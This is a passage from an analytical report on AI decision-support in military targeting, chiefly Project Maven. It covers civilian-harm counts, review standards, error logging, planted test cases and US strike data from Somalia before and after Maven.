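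There is some evidence that such training can work. In a 2019 study, Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Carey Morewedge gave 290 graduate students one training session against confirmation bias, some before and some after an unannounced business case. Those trained before the case were less likely to choose the solution that merely confirmed the initial theory. But a business case is much easier than watching a white Corolla for eight hours, and the inspector general didn't measure whether military training changed any decisions.

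The plan also told the Joint Staff to standardise the words that operations and intelligence staff use for degrees of certainty. The DoD Inspector General thought the changes might not meet the plan's intent, and the Joint Staff disagreed. Common wording helps when information passes through several people, because a pilot can otherwise be told as fact something the analyst called only probable.

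#### Incident reports

The incident database was due to start operating on 1 October 2025. It would have stored reports in a standard format, along with lessons from them, and could have helped the US corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. The commander in charge of the Iran war said in May, on the day the inspector general's report came out, that the US had no means to corroborate such reports, according to The Intercept (2026).

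A better system might resemble the one used in aviation. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential safety reports from pilots and others for the US aviation regulator, which gives people who report honest mistakes some protection from penalties. NASA alerts those who can correct the hazards reported. A similar system for AI would have to send reports to the designers, who otherwise learn little from errors that reviewers correct without reporting them. It would also leave out more errors than the aviation system does, because a targeting team may never learn that it struck the wrong building, whereas a pilot usually notices a near miss.

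#### How far to trust the findings

Critics disagree about whether the inspector general's report was too harsh or too gentle. The Joint Staff wanted several conclusions removed, but the inspectors said the Joint Staff had offered no additional evidence for its objections. According to The Intercept, a former chief of harm assessments at the Pentagon's civilian-protection centre called the report a "whitewash" that played down the damage. Just Security notes concerns about the office's independence after the previous inspector general was dismissed, but says many of the findings match earlier research by the Center for Civilians in Conflict.

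The larger weakness is that the report measured whether offices carried out the plan, not whether the plan saved anyone. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, recommended setting performance goals to measure this, but the Pentagon rejected the recommendation. Officials told Allam that the policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the past year. They are probably right that specialists who look for civilians find more of them, but nobody can quantify the effect.

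### The checks added to Maven

The tools that Palantir added to Maven after Minab look for inconsistencies and for facts that would disqualify a target, according to an unnamed person quoted by the Los Angeles Times. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, citing Bloomberg, reports that Centcom, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes. The software now helps analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. The military also uses more publicly available information and has tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

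A machine that rechecks the same intelligence is only partly independent. It can detect that a file calls a building a barracks while a photograph in the same file shows a football pitch, and it can flag an entry that is ten years old. But if every document in the file repeats the same wrong label, it will find no inconsistency. Public information is more valuable because a school's website doesn't depend on the Pentagon's database.

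How independent the check is also depends on the model doing it, because a second image model may well misread the same roof that the first one did. If staff come to treat an unflagged target as cleared, they will be relying on Maven much as some did before the strike.

According to The Yeshiva World, Maven still can't correct the authoritative database by itself. That limit is reasonable, since software that can rewrite records could also spread its own errors. But it means a person has to correct the entry after every valid flag, or the next planner will start from the same mistake. The only published evidence that the tools work is one source's statement that they have caught some anomalies. Outsiders can't tell how well the tools work without knowing how many errors they missed and how many valid targets they wrongly flagged.

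### What the rules require

US Directive 3000.09, last revised in January 2023, is the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. It requires developers to design weapons that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" and to test them under realistic conditions. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's status and switch its functions on and off. Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though some defensive systems are exempt.

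The directive doesn't specify how long a person must look, what evidence they must see or how often the result may be wrong. The US government has argued that the right level of judgement depends on the weapon and the situation, and missile defence and a planned strike do call for different levels. But a term flexible enough to cover both leaves a reviewer who has 86 seconds with no specific requirement to cite. The directive covers weapon systems, so it is also unclear how far it applies to software that only recommends targets.

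The ICRC takes a stricter position. In 2021 it asked states to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects people can't sufficiently predict. For all other autonomous weapons, it asked states to limit the targets, the area and duration of use, and the situations in which forces use them. People would also have to be able to supervise these weapons effectively, intervene in time and switch them off. The ICRC holds that the law binds people, so people must make the legal judgements about an attack and may use a decision-support system's output only to inform those judgements.

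This describes who must judge, but it sets no minimum time, number of sources or acceptable error rate either. It is also only a recommendation, so states can ignore it. The laws of war do require attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target. UN investigators found that the US failed to do this in the Minab case and said that the failure "went beyond negligence", the Los Angeles Times reports.

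"Feasible" is as open to interpretation as "appropriate", but better tools arguably make it a more demanding standard. Searching public records by hand for 1,000 buildings may be unrealistic in the week before a war. If software can do it in minutes, skipping the search is much harder to defend. A military could let inspectors check compliance with both standards by requiring reviewers to record which separate source they consulted, its date and how long they spent.

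### The cost of slowing down

A serious argument against more review is that it can slow strikes. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, Maven helped US forces strike ten times as many targets on the first day of the war with Iran as had been possible before. If review cut that number sharply, surviving missile launchers could fire at cities and bases, and those deaths would also result from a decision about review. War on the Rocks, an outlet for defence analysis, accepts that Western forces may have to match their adversaries' pace, and warns that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saves.

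A reviewer may also face what the article calls a "triage trap", in which software decides which options a commander ever sees. Extra time to study those options won't reveal a better one that the software left out. The article proposes using AI for oversight as well, as a permanent red team that argues against each recommendation. This could make review both faster and better, provided the red team doesn't depend on the same data and models as the system it criticises.

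Errors also harm the attacker, which counters the argument for speed. Officials from the Joint Staff and the regional commands told the DoD Inspector General that hitting the wrong target wastes munitions and takes staff away from their usual work. They also listed damaged alliances, local resistance, propaganda for the enemy and longer wars. Misidentification can kill the attacker's own partners. *Maven's dawn*, an Airwars investigation (Shabibi, 2026), reports that a US strike in Somalia in September 2016 killed up to 22 friendly troops.

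Some of these harms can be measured. In 2010 Luke Condra and colleagues found that when NATO-led forces killed civilians in Afghanistan, insurgent attacks in the same district increased over the following weeks. The finding comes from comparing places and periods, not from an experiment, and a short air war against a state may not produce the same reaction.

Shabibi also found no evidence that early military AI reduced civilian harm in Somalia, where harm increased when the US introduced the technology. The US loosened its rules for strikes there at about the same time, in 2017, so the increase doesn't show that AI was to blame, but it is a reason not to assume that faster software makes strikes more precise.

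Specifying the target resolves much of the disagreement. For a planned attack, review requires extra staff more than extra days, since ten people could finish the 74 hours of third reviews in the earlier example in under eight hours. For a Patriot crew, the review has to happen before the battle, when engineers and commanders choose which radar signals count as a missile, where the system may fire and whether it fires by default if nobody answers.

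## Measuring whether hybrid teams make fewer errors

To find out whether new software or extra review has reduced a team's errors, a headquarters must record four things for each case: the person's judgement before seeing the machine's answer, the machine's output, the final decision, and the truth once it is known. It should also record the software version and the age of the evidence, since a difference in either can change the error rates.

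### What a log can show

In an invented example, a headquarters learns that 100 sites on its old target lists were civilian. Its log records how a reviewer and a software tool had classified each one.

| Reviewer's first judgement | Software | Sites | Sites the team missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 73 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 7 | 2 |
| Wrong | Right | 12 | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 8 | 8 |

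The reviewer alone missed 20 sites, the software alone missed 15 and the team missed 16, so the team beat the reviewer but not the software. The reviewer switched from a right answer to the software's wrong one twice, and kept a wrong answer six times when the software was right. If the team had settled every disagreement correctly, it would have missed only eight sites.

The log also gives the error correlation, by rearranging the earlier formula for the chance that both miss:

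r = (share both missed − ab) / √(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

Here that is (0.08 − 0.03) / 0.143, or 0.35. With only 100 sites, the true value could plausibly be from about 0.1 to 0.6. A similar table for valid targets gives the false alarms.

Without a record of the reviewer's first judgement, the headquarters would know only that the software missed 15 sites and the team missed 16, including 10 that the software also missed. It could not tell that the reviewer had judged two of those 10 correctly before seeing the software's answer.

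The choice of which cases to investigate can distort the results even more. Suppose staff check only the sites that the reviewer or the software objected to. The eight civilian sites that both missed would never be checked, so the log would contain the other 92 and no shared misses. The reviewer's miss rate would appear to be 13 per cent and the software's 8 per cent, with a correlation of about −0.11. The headquarters would wrongly conclude that each reliably caught the other's mistakes. This is another reason to check a random sample of the sites that neither of them had questioned.

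The US military apparently can't always say whether a strike involved AI. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) examines the death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, in the February 2024 attacks on Iraq and Syria, for which Centcom had said it used Maven. A military spokesperson first told Airwars there was no indication that the strike that killed al-Rawi had involved AI, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether it was one of the strikes that had relied on Maven. Airwars has read hundreds of US civilian-harm assessments and says they don't examine the technology used to choose targets.

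Recording this shouldn't be difficult. According to the same article, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs part of Maven, already puts a standard disclosure on AI-generated intelligence products. Copying the disclosure into the strike record would show that AI was involved, though not how much it influenced the decision.

Each log entry also has to include the question being answered. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes an attack near the Syrian village of Barisha during the 2019 raid on the leader of Islamic State. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor, Barakat, said that he and two friends were farm workers on their way home. The attack killed both friends and blew off his right arm. The US military rejected his claim.

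The result depends on which judgment is scored. Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, but if Barakat's account is true, the team raised a fatal false alarm by treating the people inside as a threat. Evaluators using a log that recorded only detections would count the night as a success for the software.

### Why the truth is hard to find

In 2025 the US bombed the Houthi movement in Yemen for seven weeks. The Pentagon later accepted that it had killed 153 civilians there in three incidents, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). Pentagon staff relied on US intelligence, imagery and public reports, and didn't visit the sites or interview anyone. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) counts at least 224 civilian deaths in at least 30 incidents. CBS News cites an earlier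 Airwars figure of at least 258 and says the military was still assessing 15 other incidents.

The military and Airwars report similar death tolls for the strikes they both count. The military accepted 80 deaths at Ras Isa port, where Airwars counted at least 84, and five in an attack on the capital, Sanaa, where Airwars had initially counted three or four. Most of the gap between their totals therefore comes from incidents that Airwars includes and the military doesn't. Airwars had referred all three accepted incidents to the military, so the official count might have been even lower without an outside monitor.

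The gap between outside and military counts is proportionally much larger in Somalia. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* (archived copy) estimates that US actions since 2007 had killed between 91 and 167 civilians, while the US military had confirmed five deaths. The Pentagon's latest report adds one more. Outside counts depend on how much evidence is required. Local sources alleged between 244 and 407 deaths, and Airwars reached its lower range by including only incidents that the US had confirmed or for which Airwars considered the reporting fair.

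The military's standard of proof can make its count of civilian deaths too low. US Africa Command (AFRICOM) confirmed that it carried out strikes near the Somali town of Jamaame on 14 and 15 November 2025. But it said the evidence didn't show that the strikes had more likely than not caused the 10 to 12 reported civilian deaths, according to UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link civilian deaths near Jamaame to US strikes*. AFRICOM didn't say whether it had interviewed witnesses. A monitoring network led by the UN refugee agency recorded 12 civilian deaths in the area over the following three days, but ground forces were also fighting there, so its data can't show who caused each death.

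Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that each of ten strikes killed ten civilians. Under AFRICOM's standard, the official total is zero, though the best estimate is 40 deaths. A strike with a 60 per cent chance counts in full, so overcounts can offset undercounts. They won't if most allegations stay below the standard because nobody has looked for better evidence.

A change in targeting rules can also change the number of errors recorded. The Intercept (2020) reports experts' concerns that, under looser targeting standards, the US may count more of the civilians it kills as combatants. The recorded error rate could then fall without any improvement in targeting.

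Even a perfect casualty count wouldn't give a team's error rate, because civilians can die in a strike on a correctly identified target. To know whether the team made a mistake, investigators have to establish what the building was or who was in the car.

Relief organisations have a different gap in their records, because they commonly survey people who have received aid but have less reason to return to places they turned down. Suppose 100 villages ask for food, and an agency supplies 40 and refuses 60. It surveys the 40 and finds that four could have managed without help, so it knows it made four false alarms, but not how many of the 60 refusals were misses.

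If the agency visits a random 20 of the refused villages and finds five in need, it can estimate that it missed about 15 in all, though the true number could be below 10 or close to 30. The agency can also still help the villages it finds in need.

### Planted cases

An organisation can also test a team by mixing cases with known answers into the team's ordinary work. Airport security does this with threat image projection, in which software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and notifies the screener of the test afterwards.

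A headquarters could test a team by taking the file of a former barracks that is now a school, restoring the old label and putting the file in the reviewers' queue. Reviewers and software would judge it as usual. Because the headquarters already knows the truth, the log is complete as soon as the team decides. The system must block the planted file from reaching anyone who orders strikes, or the test could get the school bombed. The headquarters also needs to plant files of valid targets to measure false alarms.

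#### How many cases a test needs

If a team has a miss rate of *p*, the chance that it gets through *n* independent cases without a miss is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

A team that misses 1 per cent of cases has a 4.9 per cent chance (0.99 to the power of 300) of missing none in a test of 300, and a team with a higher miss rate has a smaller chance. If a team misses none, the headquarters can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that its miss rate on such cases is below 1 per cent. At that confidence level, the upper limit on the miss rate after a perfect score is about 3 divided by the number of cases, so showing that the rate is below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 cases without a miss.

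Even a good team will often fail this test. If the true miss rate is 0.5 per cent, half the limit, the team has only a 22 per cent chance of having no misses in 300 cases. The headquarters can plan a larger test that allows for some misses. It needs about 470 cases to show that the rate is below 1 per cent if there is one miss, and about 630 if there are two. It has to choose the size in advance, because adding cases until the result looks good would make it more likely that a team with a miss rate above the limit passes.

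Planted cases must also be about as rare as real ones, because people miss more of what they seldom see. If 2 per cent of real files contain a civilian site, 300 planted sites must be spread across a queue of 15,000 files. A headquarters that reviews 1,000 files a week would need 15 weeks to get through them.

The calculation assumes that the cases are independent. Suppose the 300 files consist of ten versions each of 30 schools, and a team that recognises one version of a school tends to recognise the others. If the correlation between results for the same school is 0.5, the 300 files are worth only about 55 independent ones:

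300 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 55

A perfect score would then show only that the miss rate is below about 5 per cent.

#### Cases unlike those planted

A perfect score shows only how well the team handles the kinds of case in the test. Suppose 90 per cent of the civilian sites on a real list resemble the planted ones, and the team misses 1 per cent of that group. The other 10 per cent have wrong records and nothing in the file to reveal the mistake, so the team misses all of them. The team could get a perfect score on the test and still miss 10.9 per cent of the civilian sites on the real list.

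This will tend to happen because staff can plant only errors they have thought of. The most convenient source is past mistakes that somebody caught, and these are probably easier to spot than the ones nobody noticed. The headquarters should also repeat the test after a major software update or a move to a new region.

Planted cases measure how well the team catches known kinds of error. An agency also needs random checks of real cases on the ground, which can reveal kinds of error that nobody thought to plant. These checks can't replace planted cases because they find few examples of rare errors.

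### Strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

In November 2026 Shabibi compared US strikes in Somalia in the two years before and after Maven arrived there in December 2017. Military and AI specialists had few public figures on this question before then. The strike and casualty data come from Airwars, which has tracked alleged US strikes in the country since 2007. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) summarizes Shabibi's article and gives the main figures, from which deaths per strike can be calculated.

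| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to the US | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. He doesn't claim that Maven caused the increase. He acknowledges other causes and says AI's role is nearly impossible to establish because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it.

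Most of the increase came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher rate accounts for the other 19.

The rise in harm per strike could be due to chance. The published fractions imply that about nine of the 64 earlier strikes and a little over 30 of the 153 later ones harmed civilians. The difference is about six percentage points, with a margin of error of roughly 11 points. Deaths per strike are even less certain, because a single strike that kills many people can change the average.

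#### Rules, tempo and enemy

In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities. The Intercept reports that this removed a rule requiring near certainty that a strike wouldn't injure or kill civilians. Oladipo (2026), in *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump*, adds that the changes that year let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes. The US also used private contractors more, according to Bot Mutiny.

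The new rules were therefore in force for only about nine of the 24 months before Maven, but for all of the 24 months after it. Comparing those nine months with the later period would largely remove the effect of the rule change. The published totals don't allow this comparison, and nine months of strikes would be a very small sample.

Looser rules alone could explain the increase. The Intercept (2025) reports that casualty counts also rose in Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria and Yemen after Trump relaxed targeting principles in his first term. But Maven was also in use in Iraq and Syria from December 2017, so the effect of the rules can't be separated from Maven's in those two countries either.

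The number of strikes was already rising before Maven arrived. AFRICOM's counts, which differ from Airwars', rose from about 15 in 2016 to 35 in 2017, then to 47 in 2018 and 63 in 2019. Maven may still have contributed to the later increase, since finding more targets was one of its purposes. If it did, some of the additional deaths resulted from AI, even if each strike was as accurate as before. Adjusting for the number of strikes would hide that effect.

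The US also began striking a second enemy in November 2017, a Somali branch of Islamic State, in addition to its main opponent, al-Shabaab. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* describes an investigation of 884 air operations in four countries, which found that operations against Islamic State caused more civilian casualties than those against any other group. The investigation linked night and early-morning strikes to especially high losses, so a fair comparison would have to adjust for the time of day. Human rights groups also paid more attention to Somalia after the air campaign grew, which could have increased the share of deaths recorded.

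The Somalia figures therefore can't separate Maven's effect from the others, so they can't rule out a benefit. If looser rules raised deaths per strike by 65 per cent and Maven cut them by 20 per cent, deaths per strike would have risen by 32 per cent overall, which matches the rise in the figures.

The sample is also too small to reveal a modest improvement. Suppose Maven reduced the share of strikes that harm civilians by a quarter, from one in seven to about one in nine. Researchers would need about 1,340 strikes with Maven and as many without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that reduction, even if everything else stayed the same.

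The early software may not have helped much. According to Bot Mutiny, Katrina Manson's book on Maven says the first models correctly detected less than 30 per cent of objects in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10 per cent. But these figures aren't specific to Somalia, and the models may have done better there because developers first trained them on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. The article includes a reply from Palantir but none from the Pentagon.

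### Claims that AI has reduced errors

Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. The Israeli army argues that its AI systems make attacks more precise, according to the Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death*. Neither claim comes with a count of errors made with and without the software.

The best-known figures for Maven measure output, not accuracy. Airwars reports that Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said a targeting team of 20 people using Maven had outperformed the cell of about 2,000 that supported the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* (2026), an opinion newsletter, notes that a 2024 exercise aimed for 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, or one every 72 seconds per operator.

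Official casualty figures alone can't show whether the Maven software saves civilians, because deaths also depend on how much the US is fighting. According to CBS News, the Pentagon reported that US operations killed nearly 500 civilians in 2017, one in 2023 and two in 2024, while use of Maven grew. But the US fought much less after leaving Afghanistan, and deaths rose again when it bombed Yemen in 2025, though it still had Maven. For the same reason, the Somalia figures don't prove that AI kills civilians.

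There is a better case that AI could help with particular kinds of error. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022) analysed thousands of incidents to identify how military operations had harmed civilians. In one, a pilot wrongly linked information about a threat to a place where there were civilians and friendly troops, much as the crew over Kunduz linked a description to the wrong compound. Software that compared the two locations might catch such a mistake. Studying past incidents is a good way to decide what to build, but it doesn't show that the resulting tool works in combat.

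Evidence from aid is more encouraging but limited. In Togo, the phone-data model did better than targeting by area when researchers checked it against household surveys, but they compared ways of ranking people and did not test whether a hybrid team does better than its members working alone. The results of early cash payments in Bangladesh support acting early, but they can't show whether using the forecast led to better timing than experienced officials would have chosen.

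#### A fairer comparison

The laboratory experiments and the MASAI trial could compare people with and without AI because the researchers controlled who received it. Field comparisons are harder once everyone uses the same system. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion article, says Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran, which would leave hardly any strikes made without it for comparison.

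A military could still run a controlled test on old target files if someone has since established what the sites were. It would randomly assign each file to a team with AI or a team without it, and compare both with the software alone. It could also run new software alongside a working team and log the software's answers without showing them to the team. This would show how strongly the software's errors correlate with the team's before anyone relied on the software, but not how reviewers would respond to its advice.

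An aid agency that can't map every district on the first day could choose at random which ones to map first. Suppose staff without a map overlook 30 per cent of villages in need, and the agency hopes the map will cut this to 20 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that improvement, it would have to include about 290 villages in need in each group, or more if errors tend to cluster within districts. Surveyors would have to visit villages that received nothing as well as those that received aid.
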